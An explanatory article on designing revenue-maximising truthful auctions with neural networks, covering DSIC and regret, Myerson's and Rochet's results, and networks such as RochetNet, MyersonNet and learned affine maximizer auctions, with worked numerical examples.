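# Learning auctions with neural networks: building truthfulness in or penalising its violation

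## What makes an auction truthful, and why use a neural network to design one?

An auction is a set of rules that uses bids to decide who gets which items and how much each bidder pays. Governments use auctions to sell radio spectrum, and search engines use them to sell advertising slots. Auction design is the part of economics that looks for good rules, and one of its oldest goals is to earn the seller as much as possible on average. Economists have known how to do this for a single item since 1981, but for several items and several bidders they have exact answers only in special cases. Since 2017, computer scientists have therefore trained neural networks to find high-revenue auctions, an approach called differentiable economics. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced RegretNet, an early and influential network of this kind.

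Only the bidders know what the items are worth to them, so the seller has to ask. Bidders will misstate their values if that gets them a better deal. An auction is truthful if bidders can never do better by misstating their values.

### Truthful and untruthful auctions

In an auction with $n$ bidders and $m$ items, bidder $i$ has a private value $v_{ij}$ for item $j$. Most research assumes additive bidders, meaning that a bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items in it. The seller does not know the values but knows the probability distribution $F$ they are drawn from, which is a strong but standard assumption.

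An auction consists of an allocation rule $g$ and a payment rule $p$. When the bidders submit bids $b$, bidder $i$ receives item $j$ with probability $g_{ij}(b)$ and pays $p_i(b)$. No item can go out more than once, so the probabilities for each item add up to at most 1. The bidder's utility is the value of what it receives minus what it pays:

$$u_i(v_i; b) = \sum_j v_{ij}\, g_{ij}(b) - p_i(b).$$

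If everyone bids their true values, the seller's expected revenue is $\mathbb{E}_{v\sim F}\big[\sum_i p_i(v)\big]$.

Two familiar auctions for one item show how much the payment rule matters. The highest bidder wins in both, but pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Suppose bidder A values the item at 10. The table gives A's utility for four possible bids when rival B bids either 6 or 12.

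| A's bid | Second price, B bids 6 | First price, B bids 6 | Second price, B bids 12 | First price, B bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (true value) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 4 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

In the second-price auction, A's bid affects only whether A wins, since B's bid sets the price. A wants to win exactly when that price is below 10, and a bid of 10 achieves this whatever B does. In the first-price auction, A pays its own bid if it wins, so bidding 10 guarantees a utility of zero. A does better by bidding a little above 6, if it can guess B's bid.

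The second-price auction is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), which is the precise meaning of "truthful" in most of this literature. Bidding one's true values is a best choice whatever the others bid. Writing $b_{-i}$ for the bids of everyone except $i$, the condition is

$$u_i(v_i; (v_i, b_{-i})) \;\ge\; u_i(v_i; (b_i, b_{-i})) \quad \text{for all } i,\ v_i,\ b_i,\ b_{-i}.$$

A second requirement, individual rationality (IR), is that a truthful bidder never loses by taking part: $u_i(v_i; (v_i, b_{-i})) \ge 0$ for all $i$, $v_i$ and $b_{-i}$. Both auctions in the table satisfy it, including the first-price auction, where a truthful bidder's utility is always zero.

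Regret measures how far an auction falls short of DSIC. A misreport is any bid that differs from the true values, and the regret of bidder $i$ is the most it could gain by some misreport $r$ with the other bids fixed:

$$\mathrm{rgt}_i(v) = \max_{r}\, u_i(v_i; (r, v_{-i})) \;-\; u_i(v_i; v).$$

With values of 10 and 6, A's regret in the first-price auction is 4, because A could win the item by bidding and paying just above 6. (Strictly, A can approach a gain of 4 but not reach it.) In the second-price auction, regret is zero at every combination of values. Expected regret is the average over these combinations, $\mathbb{E}_{v\sim F}[\mathrm{rgt}_i(v)]$. Since regret cannot be negative, an average of zero means that regret is zero everywhere except possibly at combinations of values that have probability zero.

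A weaker notion of truthfulness is Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC). It requires truth to be best only on average over the others' values, and only if the others bid truthfully:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}\big[u_i(v_i; (v_i, v_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}\big[u_i(v_i; (v_i', v_{-i}))\big] \quad \text{for all } i,\ v_i,\ v_i'.$$

An auction can be BIC and still be far from DSIC. Suppose two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays half its own bid. If the rival is truthful, a bidder with value $v$ who bids $r$ wins with probability $r$ and pays $r/2$, for an expected utility of $r(v - r/2)$. This is highest at $r = v$, so the auction is BIC. But a bidder with value 0.8 who learns that its rival bid 0.2 can cut its bid to just above 0.2 and raise its utility from 0.4 to almost 0.7. Averaged over all pairs of values, each bidder's expected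 regret is 1/8, while its expected utility from truthful bidding is only 1/6. Expected regret tests DSIC because the bidder picks the best misreport for each set of rival bids before the average is taken, whereas BIC averages over rival bids before the bidder picks its misreport.

Designers usually prefer DSIC because bidders don't have to form beliefs about their rivals. But it can reduce the seller's revenue, as Andrew Yao showed for two items.

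### The revelation principle

Many real auctions are not truthful, but by the revelation principle, a truthful auction can reproduce the equilibrium outcome of any of them, so a search confined to truthful auctions misses no good candidates. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) gives a short proof. It starts with any auction and any equilibrium of it, meaning a bidding strategy for each bidder from which none of them gains by departing. In a new auction, the seller asks the bidders for their values, works out the bids that the old strategies would have produced, and applies the old rules to those bids. When bidders report their true values, the outcome is the same as before. Nobody gains by lying to the seller, because the same bidder could then have gained in the old auction by, in Myerson's phrase, "lying to himself", and in equilibrium no such gain exists. The half-price auction above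 is this construction applied to the first-price auction, where two bidders with uniform values each bid half their value in equilibrium.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey written for that year's economics prize, Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists later extended it independently to Bayesian equilibria. The survey also notes that an auction may have other, worse equilibria, and that the principle does not stop bidders from ending up in one. The principle still greatly simplifies designing auctions with a computer, because the program can take values as input and produce allocations and payments as output, without modelling how bidders strategise.

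### One item and several

Myerson used the principle to solve the one-item problem. Let bidder $i$'s value have cumulative distribution $F_i$ and density $f_i$. Its virtual value is

$$\varphi_i(v) = v - \frac{1 - F_i(v)}{f_i(v)}.$$

The subtracted term is the discount the seller must give the same bidder when its value is higher than $v$, so that it does not pretend its value is $v$. If virtual values rise with values, the optimal auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it is not negative, and charges the lowest bid that would still have won. For other distributions, Myerson adds a smoothing step. For values uniform between 0 and 1, the virtual value is $2v - 1$, which reaches zero at $v = 1/2$, so the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2. With two bidders it earns 5/12 on average, compared with 1/3 without the reserve.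 Myerson imposed only the Bayesian constraint, but the solution is also DSIC, so with one item and independent values, requiring the stronger guarantee does not reduce the seller's expected revenue.

This works because a bidder's private information is a single number, so truthfulness requires only that a higher bid never lower the chance of winning. With several items, a bidder can exaggerate one value while understating another, and the sale of one item changes what the seller can charge for the rest. Selling each item by Myerson's rule is then generally no longer optimal. For example, suppose a single buyer values each of two items at 1 or 2, independently and with equal probability. Selling the items separately earns an average of 1 from each, whether the price is 1 or 2, for a total of 2. Selling them only as a pair at a price of 3 earns an average of 2.25, because the buyer declines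 only when both items are worth 1, which happens a quarter of the time.

*Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) lists more serious complications than bundling that researchers have found with just one additive buyer. The best auction may have to sell lottery tickets for items, sometimes from a continuum of lotteries, and its revenue can fall when the buyer's values rise.

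With several bidders, exact solutions are rare. *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction* (Yao, 2016) solved the case of two items and any number of bidders in which every value is independently either low ($a$) or high ($b$). Its formulas cover both DSIC and BIC, and the two optimal revenues are equal only when selling the items separately is already best. *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (Mertzanidis and Terzoglou, 2025) extended the BIC result to any number of two-valued items, and Liu and colleagues did the same for DSIC in October 2026. They also proved that the problem becomes #P-hard once the number of possible values is part of the input, even with a single buyer and even with only two items. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a difficult puzzle, and computer scientists do not expect an efficient algorithm for it.

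All of these results concern values from a short list. *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (Okada and Mikami, November 2026) gave the first closed-form DSIC solution for several additive bidders, several items and independent values from one continuous distribution. Two bidders compete for two items, and all four values are uniform between $c$ and $c+1$, with $c$ at least 91/15 (about 6.07). The optimal auction normally gives both items to the bidder with the higher total. It splits them only if each bidder beats the other on a different item by more than 1/3, and the seller keeps both if neither total exceeds a reserve slightly above $2c$. The proof is computer-checked. It does not cover $c = 0$, with values between 0 and 1, which is the standard test problem for neural networks and is still open.

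### Design by linear programming

Researchers used computers to design auctions well before they used neural networks. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, in which a program computes the best auction for a particular distribution of values. The early method was linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. It needs a finite list of possible values, so the designer first rounds the values into bins. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) write out the linear program in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*. Its unknowns are the allocation probabilities $g_{ij}(v)$ and payments $p_i(v)$ at every combination $v$ of binned values, and its objective is expected revenue. There is one DSIC constraint for each possible misreport at each combination. IR is included by letting bidders report "not taking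 part", which gives them nothing and charges them nothing.

For binned values the solution is exactly optimal and truthful, but the problem quickly becomes very large. With $k$ bins per value there are $k^{nm}$ combinations, so two bidders, three items and five bins give $5^6 = 15{,}625$. Each combination has six allocation probabilities and two payments to solve for, making 125,000 unknowns in all. Each bidder also has $5^3 - 1 = 124$ possible misreports at every combination, which gives nearly 3.9 million truthfulness constraints. A third bidder would raise the number of combinations to almost two million.

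Dütting and colleagues took 69 hours to solve the two-bidder program with a commercial solver, for values uniform between 0 and 1. When values were no longer confined to the bins, rounding each to the nearest bin gave poor results, with an average regret of 0.019 and an average IR violation of 0.027. Some bidders therefore paid more than their items were worth to them, and the revenue of 1.53 came partly from those overcharges. RegretNet took about nine hours on the same problem and earned 1.291, with regret below 0.001 and no IR violations. Finer bins would have improved the linear program's result, but the team could not solve a program with finer bins within a week.

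Symmetry can shrink the program when bidders or items are interchangeable. Requiring only the weaker BIC condition shrinks it more, because a bidder's incentives then depend only on what it receives on average over the others' values. DSIC constraints must hold separately for every set of rival bids, and Liu and colleagues know of no general way to compress them.

### Auction design as a learning problem

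A neural network replaces the giant table of allocations and payments with a function. Its inputs are the bids, its outputs are the allocation probabilities and payments, and its adjustable weights $w$ determine the rules $g^w$ and $p^w$. The number of weights does not have to grow with the number of value combinations, and the network accepts continuous values without binning. Dütting and colleagues state the training problem as follows. Draw $L$ sample profiles $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(L)}$ from $F$, each containing the values of all bidders, and solve

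$$\max_w \; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\, p_1^w\big(v^{(\ell)}\big) + \dots + p_n^w\big(v^{(\ell)}\big) \Big] \quad \text{subject to the auction } (g^w, p^w) \text{ being truthful.}$$

Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average payment. The payment serves as the score because nobody has the correct answers that ordinary supervised learning would compare the output with. Dütting and colleagues also bound how far revenue and regret on fresh values can differ from those on the training sample. This gap shrinks as the sample grows, provided the class of networks is not too rich.

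The training procedure feeds samples of bidders' true values to the network as bids, which is valid only if bidders would bid their true values. Without the truthfulness constraint, training would find the rule that charges every winner its full bid, and the calculated revenue would be too high because sensible bidders would bid less than their values. For example, in a first-price auction with values of 10 and 6, the calculated revenue is 10, but A can gain by bidding less.

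Truthfulness is hard to impose on a network because it must hold for every bidder, every value and every possible misreport, while gradient-based training works with averages over samples. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the two main responses. One is a hard-wired constraint, where the structure of the network makes the auction truthful for every setting of the weights. The other is a penalty method, which allows violations of truthfulness during training but adds a penalty for expected regret to the loss.

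## How can truthfulness be built in when there is one bidder or one item?

An auction with a single bidder amounts to a list of possible allocations and their prices, which economists call a menu. Each report the bidder could make leads to one option on the menu. If the auction always picks the option that is best for the bidder given its reported values, the bidder has no reason to misreport them. A network that stores a menu and picks from it this way is therefore truthful whatever its weights are, so training only has to maximise revenue. A different construction gives the same guarantee for several bidders and one item.

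### Rochet's characterisation

In 1987 the economist Jean-Charles Rochet described exactly which one-bidder mechanisms are truthful. With one bidder, the allocation $g(v)$ and the price $p(v)$ depend only on its own report, and its utility from the truth is $u(v) = g(v)\cdot v - p(v)$. The DSIC condition then shrinks to

$$u(v) = \max_{v'} \big[\, g(v')\cdot v - p(v') \,\big].$$

For any fixed report $v'$, the expression in brackets is a linear function of the true values $v$, and its slopes are the probabilities $g(v')$. The maximum of linear functions is convex, meaning that its graph only bends upwards. At each $v$, the truthful report gives the highest of these functions. The slope of $u$ in the direction of item $j$ is therefore $g_j(v)$, the probability that the bidder gets item $j$.

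The argument also works in reverse, as Yiannis Giannakopoulos explains in *Bounding the Optimal Revenue of Selling Multiple Goods* (2014). Take any convex function $u$ whose slopes lie between 0 and 1, use its slopes at $v$ as the allocation $g(v)$, and charge $p(v) = g(v)\cdot v - u(v)$. A convex function never dips below its tangents, so

$$u(v) \;\ge\; u(v') + g(v')\cdot(v - v') \;=\; g(v')\cdot v - p(v').$$

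The left side is the bidder's utility from reporting truthfully and the right side is its utility from reporting $v'$, so the mechanism is truthful. At a kink in the graph, the bidder is indifferent between options, so the mechanism can choose any of them. Individual rationality requires only that $u$ is never negative.

In the simplest example, a single item is sold at a fixed price of 1/2. A bidder with value $v$ has utility $\max(v - 1/2,\, 0)$. The slope of this function is 0 for values below 1/2, where the bidder does not buy, and 1 for values above 1/2, where the bidder buys.

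A seller facing one bidder can therefore search over convex functions without imposing a truthfulness constraint. This search covers every truthful mechanism, because each one corresponds to some convex function.

### RochetNet

Dütting and colleagues turned Rochet's result into a network with a single hidden layer, which they called RochetNet. Each hidden unit holds one menu option $k$, consisting of allocation probabilities $x_k$ and a price $p_k$. The network computes

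$$u(b) = \max\Big\{ \max_{k=1,\dots,K} \big( x_k\cdot b - p_k \big),\; 0 \Big\},$$

where the final zero stands for a free option of getting nothing. The bidder receives the option that attains the maximum and pays its price. The trainable weights are the probabilities and prices themselves, and after each training step the program moves any probability that has left the range from 0 to 1 back into it.

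No setting of the weights can make RochetNet untruthful:

1. The menu is fixed before the bidder reports, so a report can change only which option the bidder gets.
2. A truthful report selects the option with the highest $x_k\cdot v - p_k$, which is the bidder's true utility.
3. A misreport selects an option from the same menu, so it cannot do better.

The free option also guarantees individual rationality, because a truthful bidder never gets anything worse than nothing for nothing.

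The maximum causes trouble in training, however. Suppose a bidder in the training sample chooses an option priced at 0.60. A tiny price rise increases the bidder's payment by the same amount, but a large enough rise makes the bidder switch to a cheaper option, and the payment suddenly drops. Gradient-based training uses only the effect of tiny changes, so it would include the gain from every price rise but leave out the lost sales, and would raise prices until nobody bought anything.

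Dütting and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a softmax during training. The simulated bidder gets option $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{\kappa (x_k\cdot v - p_k)}$, where $\kappa$ is a constant they set to 1,000. The best option still gets nearly all the probability unless another is almost as good. But a price rise now gradually lowers the chance of a sale, and the gradient includes this drop.

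A seller must replace the softmax with the exact maximum before using the auction, because the softmax version is not truthful. Suppose the menu offers one item at 0.50 and $\kappa$ is 1,000. A bidder with a value of 0.501 would get the item with probability 0.73 by bidding truthfully, and could raise this close to 1 by bidding much higher. The gain would be less than 0.0003, but any gain from misreporting breaks the guarantee of truthfulness. A truthful bidder with a value of 0.499 would get the item with probability 0.27 and slightly overpay for it.

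Restoring the maximum changes the revenue slightly. *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* (Hertrich, Tao and Végh, 2023) bounds the difference for value distributions whose density has an upper limit. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the softmax constant and grows with the number of options.

### A worked example with two items

In 2006, Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent found the optimal menu for one additive bidder and two items, with both values uniform between 0 and 1. It offers either item for 2/3 and the pair for $(4-\sqrt{2})/3$, about 0.862. The table shows what each option is worth to a bidder with values 0.7 and 0.5, and how often a random bidder chooses it.

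| Option | Price | Utility for values (0.7, 0.5) | Share of bidders who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 33.3% |
| Item 1 | 0.667 | 0.033 | 6.5% |
| Item 2 | 0.667 | −0.167 | 6.5% |
| Both items | 0.862 | 0.338 | 53.6% |

This bidder takes the pair. It would not buy item 2 alone, because its value of 0.5 is below the price of 2/3, but adding item 2 to item 1 costs only 0.195 more. If it understated its value for item 2 as 0.1, the price of the pair would stay the same, but the network would assign it item 1 alone, and its utility would fall from 0.338 to 0.033.

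Multiplying the prices by the shares gives an expected revenue of $(12+2\sqrt{2})/27$, or about 0.549. Selling the items separately at Myerson's price of 1/2 each earns 0.5, and selling them only as a pair, at the best price of about 0.816, earns 0.544.

### How close do the learned menus come to the optimum?

RochetNet recovered this menu almost exactly in about ten minutes of training, whereas RegretNet took 11 hours on the same problem. A harder test is to add more items with uniform values. In *Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions* (2014), Giannakopoulos and Elias Koutsoupias proposed a menu for any number of items $m$, the Straight-Jacket Auction. They set the price of a bundle of $r$ items so that a buyer interested only in those items would buy at least one of them with probability $r/(m+1)$. With two items, a buyer interested in one buys it a third of the time,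 which gives the price of 2/3, and a buyer interested in both buys something two thirds of the time, which gives the price of the pair. They proved that the menu is optimal for up to six items.

Dütting and colleagues trained RochetNet for two to ten items, and its revenue was always within 0.003% of the Straight-Jacket Auction's. With six items, RochetNet's revenue was 1.943216 and the Straight-Jacket Auction's was 1.943239. These runs used 10,000 options and took about 13 hours. The researchers also made the network treat all items alike, which is harmless when the values have identical distributions. For seven to ten items, the Straight-Jacket Auction is only conjectured to be optimal. RochetNet's revenue was no higher there, which supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

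Some optimal menus include lotteries. One test used a unit-demand bidder, who wants at most one item, with values for two items drawn uniformly between 2 and 3. The optimal menu offers either item for about 2.282, or a coin toss between them for about 2.115. A bidder with values 2.5 and 2.4 prefers the coin toss, because it lowers the expected value by only 0.05 and the price by about 0.167. RochetNet handles this case by limiting the probabilities in each option to a total of at most 1. It earned 2.136, compared with the optimum of 2.137.

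RochetNet also helped to find a previously unknown optimum. Dütting and colleagues gave a bidder correlated values for two items, spread uniformly over a triangle whose width depends on a parameter $c$. They guessed a formula for the optimum from the trained menus, then proved it correct. When $c$ is at most 1, the seller should offer only the pair. When $c$ is larger, the seller should also offer item 2 together with a $1/c$ chance of item 1, for a price of 4/3. Guessing such a formula is much easier from a menu, which is a short list that a person can read, than from an ordinary deep network.

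Shen, Tang and Zuo (2018), in *Computer-aided mechanism design*, developed a similar system called MenuNet. One network outputs the whole menu. Its only input is the constant 1, because the menu doesn't depend on any bid. A second network, with no trainable parameters, takes the menu and computes what a buyer with each combination of values would choose. MenuNet uses a grid of values in training, whereas RochetNet draws fresh samples. Unlike the binning in the linear programs described earlier, the grid doesn't undermine truthfulness, because a buyer whose values fall between grid points still picks its favourite option from the finished menu.

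On the two-item example, MenuNet's menu earned at least 99.9996% of the optimum. Shen and colleagues computed this figure from the menu itself, without the softmax that they too used in training. When they limited the menu to three options, including the free one, the learned menu offered only one of the two identical items alone, for 2/3, and the pair for 5/6. They proved that this menu is the best possible at that length. It earns 59/108, or about 0.546, so leaving out one option lowers revenue by only half a percent.

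Menus also work for bidders who are not additive, as long as the program can compute what each option is worth to the bidder. *Universal Representation of Generalized Convex Functions and their Gradients* (2025) extends the construction to buyers with non-linear utilities by replacing RochetNet's linear functions with curves that describe the buyer's utility from each outcome. A bidder might also value a bundle differently from the sum of its parts, and with 150 items there are $2^{150}$ bundles. In *BundleFlow* (2025), each menu option is a probability distribution over bundles that training can reshape. For 50 to 150 items, its menus earned 1.11 to 2.23 times as much as the methods it was compared with, but their distance from the optimum is unknown.

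### Why does training find good menus?

These results are better than one would expect from the mathematics. Revenue is not a concave function of the menu, so gradient-based training could easily stop at a menu that is far from the best even though no small change improves it.

Hertrich and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. A seller offers one item at one price to a bidder whose value is spread evenly over two ranges, from 0 to 0.483 and from 0.817 to 1. A price of 1/3 earns 0.167. As the price rises further, revenue falls to 0.133 at a price of 0.483, then climbs to its maximum of 0.225 at a price of 0.817. Training that starts at a low price would settle at 1/3 and never cross the dip. Lotteries do not help if the menu has room for only one paid option.

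With three paid options, there is a way round. The seller can imagine tossing a coin to decide whether the low-price or the high-price menu applies, and letting the bidder say in advance what it would buy under each. Its choices are then:

- nothing;
- a half chance of the item for 0.167, which means buying only at the low price;
- a half chance for 0.408, which means buying only at the high price;
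- the item for certain for 0.575, which means buying at either price.

This menu earns 0.196, exactly midway between the revenues of the two original menus. As the odds of the coin change from 100% low to 100% high, one menu changes smoothly into the other and revenue rises throughout.

Hertrich and colleagues use this construction to prove that RochetNet has mode connectivity, which means that a continuous path, here made of five straight pieces, connects the two menus without much loss of revenue. They scale values so that the bidder's total is at most 1, and show that revenue along the path never falls more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ below that of the lower-earning menu. The proof needs spare options to hold the combinations, so it assumes that most of each menu is redundant. Specifically, each menu of $K+1$ options must have a set of at most $\sqrt{K+1}$ options that contains the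 bidder's choice with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

Some evidence suggests that trained menus meet this condition. In a test by Dütting and colleagues where the optimal menu is infinite, bidders used only 59 of 10,000 available options, which is fewer than the square root of 10,000 (100). Hertrich and colleagues leave a systematic check to future work. They also prove a version of their result that doesn't need this assumption, but it requires much larger menus. For two items and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the menu would need about 26 billion options, while RochetNet normally has 1,000.

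Mode connectivity makes it plausible that large menus help keep training from getting stuck, and Hertrich and colleagues suggest enlarging the menu when this happens. But mode connectivity does not prove that training will succeed. Even if a path to a better menu exists, gradient ascent may not find it, especially if the path begins with a level stretch where no small step raises revenue.

### One item and several bidders: MyersonNet

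When several bidders compete for one item, Myerson's solution shows what to look for. Dütting and colleagues built a network called MyersonNet that learns the virtual value functions and leaves the rest of the auction fixed. It works in three steps:

1. A function $\varphi_i$ turns each bid $b_i$ into a virtual bid.
2. A second-price auction with a reserve of zero gives the item to the highest virtual bid, provided it is positive.
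3. The inverse function $\varphi_i^{-1}$ turns the winner's price, which is the second-highest virtual bid or zero, back into money.

Suppose bidder A's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and B's is uniform between 0 and 5. The optimal functions for turning bids into virtual bids are $2b-1$ for A and $2b-5$ for B. If A bids 0.9 and B bids 2.8, the virtual bids are 0.8 and 0.6, so A wins despite bidding less and pays $(0.6+1)/2 = 0.8$. The seller gives up a sale to B here because handicapping B makes it pay more when it does win. For example, if B had bid 4, it would have won and paid 2.9, compared with 0.9 in an ordinary second-price auction.

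The auction is truthful for any strictly increasing functions, even badly trained ones. This is because, as in an ordinary second-price auction, the other bids alone set the price that bidder $i$ must beat to win and would then pay.

MyersonNet guarantees that the functions increase by building them from straight lines with positive slopes:

$$\varphi_i(b_i) = \min_{k}\,\max_{j}\,\big(e^{\alpha_{kj}}\, b_i + \beta_{kj}\big).$$

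The exponential is positive for any weight $\alpha_{kj}$, so each line is increasing, and maxima and minima of increasing functions are also increasing. The inverse is easy to compute by inverting each line and swapping the minimum and maximum. As with RochetNet, training uses a softmax to choose the winner, and the finished auction uses the exact rule.

Dütting and colleagues compared MyersonNet with the optimal auction and with a second-price auction without a reserve.

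| Bidders and values | Second-price | MyersonNet | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bidders, uniform on [0, 1] | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 5 bidders, bidder $i$ uniform on [0, $i$] | 2.025 | 2.305 | 2.314 |
| 3 bidders, exponential | 2.500 | 2.747 | 2.749 |
| 3 bidders, irregular | 2.210 | 2.355 | 2.368 |

The distribution in the last row needs Myerson's smoothing step, which produces flat stretches that strictly increasing functions can only approximate. MyersonNet still earned more than 99% of the optimal revenue for this distribution.

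All four tests have independent values. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) show in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* that MyersonNet can lose much more when values are correlated. In their example, two cases are equally likely. Either A values the item at 1 and B at 0, or A values it at 0.5 and B at a tiny positive amount. B's bid reveals which case applies, so a seller can charge A a price of 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, earning 0.75 on average. This is truthful, since A can't change its own price. But in MyersonNet a higher bid from B can never lower A's price, so the seller can earn at most about 0.5. RochetNet's design imposes no such loss in the one-bidder case, because a large enough menu can approximate any truthful mechanism.

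Guo and colleagues also tested MyersonNet on ten randomly generated correlated distributions with five bidders. Its revenue was 19% below an upper limit that truthful auctions may not be able to reach. Most of this gap probably comes from training. Guo and colleagues used small networks and a different training method from the original, with a regret penalty and a temporary payment network. When they trained larger networks of the same type to imitate a good allocation directly, the gap was only 3.3%. Myerson's auction, calculated as if the values were independent, had an even smaller gap of 2.4%.

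### Why the menu does not carry over to several bidders

Rochet's condition still applies when several bidders compete for several items. Michael Curry, Tuomas Sandholm and John Dickerson explain in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) that each bidder's utility must be convex in its own values for every set of rival bids. Each bidder in effect faces a menu, and its rivals' bids may change the options and prices on it. These menus are difficult to design because all the bidders choose from the same stock of items.

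Suppose a seller offers the two-item menu from the worked example to two bidders. Each wants item 1, alone or in the pair, about 60% of the time. If their values are independent, both want it about 36% of the time, but the seller has only one. Awarding it to the higher bidder at the listed price would break truthfulness, because a bidder who values the pair at 1.2 and expects to pay 0.862 would exaggerate to make sure of winning. Letting one bidder choose first and the other pick from what remains would be truthful, but it would make no use of the competition between them, which the optimal auction of Okada and Mikami relies on.

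The menus must therefore depend on rival bids in such a way that the bidders' favourite options together never use more of an item than exists. MyersonNet achieves this for one item by ranking all bidders on a single scale, but no similar ranking is known to capture every truthful auction for several items. One remedy is to choose the whole allocation jointly, as affine maximizer auctions do. Another is to give each bidder its own menu and adjust the prices until the choices are compatible.

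## How can truthfulness be built in for several bidders and several items?

In an affine maximizer auction (AMA), the seller lists complete candidate allocations before seeing any bids. No candidate sells the same item twice. The auction uses the bids to score every candidate, carries out the one with the highest score, and charges payments that make truthful bidding optimal. The seller can adjust the scoring to raise revenue without losing truthfulness, and neural networks can learn these adjustments.

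### The rules

The seller chooses three kinds of parameters:

- the candidate allocations $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the probability that bidder $i$ gets item $j$;
- a positive weight $w_i$ for each bidder;
- a boost $\lambda(A)$ for each candidate, which is a fixed number, positive or negative, that the auction adds to the candidate's score.

According to its bids, an additive bidder values candidate $A$ at $b_i(A) = \sum_j b_{ij}A_{ij}$. The auction picks

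$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} \Big[ \sum_{i} w_i\, b_i(A) + \lambda(A) \Big].$$

To write the payments, let $S_k(A) = \sum_{i\neq k} w_i\, b_i(A) + \lambda(A)$ be the score of $A$ without bidder $k$'s contribution. Bidder $k$ pays

$$p_k = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big[ \max_{A} S_k(A) - S_k(A^*) \Big].$$

The difference in brackets is how much bidder $k$'s participation lowers the rest of the score, and dividing by $w_k$ converts this loss into money. If all weights are 1, all boosts are 0 and the list contains every possible allocation, this is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, a design from the 1960s and 1970s. With additive bidders, VCG sells each item in a separate second-price auction.

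Suppose a seller offers one item to two bidders with equal weights, and gives "no sale" a boost of 0.5. The bids are 0.8 and 0.3.

| Candidate | Score | Score without bidder 1's bid |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bidder 1 gets the item | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 gets the item | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Bidder 1 wins and pays $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$. If bidder 2 had bid 0.6, bidder 1 would have paid 0.6. If both bids had been below 0.5, the seller would have kept the item. The boost therefore acts as a reserve price, and this auction is Myerson's optimum for values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

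With several items, boosts can also favour bundles. Suppose bidder A values two items at 0.9 and 0.2, and bidder B values them at 0.3 and 0.6. Under VCG, A gets item 1 for 0.3 and B gets item 2 for 0.2, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose the seller adds a boost of 0.3 to the two candidates that give both items to the same bidder. Splitting the items still has the highest score, 1.5, against 1.4 for giving both to A and 1.2 for giving both to B. The allocation therefore stays the same, but the alternative that each bidder displaces now scores 0.3 higher, so A pays 0.6 and B pays 0.5, which raises revenue to 1.1.

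With a bundle boost of $c$, the auction splits the items only if each bidder outbids the other by more than $c$ on a different item. Setting $c = 1/3$ gives the splitting rule in Okada and Mikami's optimal auction.

### Why truthful bidding is optimal

Fix the other bids and suppose bidder $k$'s true value for candidate $A$ is $v_k(A)$. Substituting the payment into its utility gives

$$u_k = v_k(A^*) - p_k = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big[ w_k v_k(A^*) + S_k(A^*) \Big] - \frac{1}{w_k}\max_{A} S_k(A).$$

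The last term does not depend on bidder $k$'s bid. The expression in the first brackets is the auction's score for $A^*$, calculated with bidder $k$'s true values. If bidder $k$ bids truthfully, the auction picks the candidate that maximises this expression. A misreport cannot make it pick a candidate that is better for bidder $k$, so the auction is DSIC.

It is also individually rational. Values are never negative, so adding $w_k v_k(A)$ to the score of every candidate cannot lower the maximum. The first term is therefore at least as large as the second when bidder $k$ is truthful.

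The same equation shows how an AMA avoids incompatible menus. In effect, bidder $k$ faces a menu on which candidate $A$ costs $[\max_{A'} S_k(A') - S_k(A)]/w_k$. With truthful bids, every bidder prefers the same candidate $A^*$, because they all maximise the same score up to a positive factor and a constant. Since $A^*$ is a feasible allocation, the bidders' choices are always compatible.

The proof holds for any weights, boosts and candidates, as long as they do not depend on the bids. A program can therefore search over all three, and every auction it tries is truthful.

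### Learning the parameters directly

Anton Likhodedov and Tuomas Sandholm began tuning AMAs on sampled values in 2004. Their list contained every allocation without lotteries. With $n$ bidders and $m$ items, there are $(n+1)^m$ such allocations, because each item can go to any bidder or to nobody. Three bidders and ten items give 1,048,576.

Lottery AMA, introduced in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, uses a shorter list, typically of 2,048 or 4,096 candidates, and learns the candidates along with the weights and boosts. For each item in each candidate, the program stores one number per bidder and one for "nobody", and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. This keeps every candidate feasible and allows lotteries. Gradient ascent adjusts all the parameters to raise the average payment.

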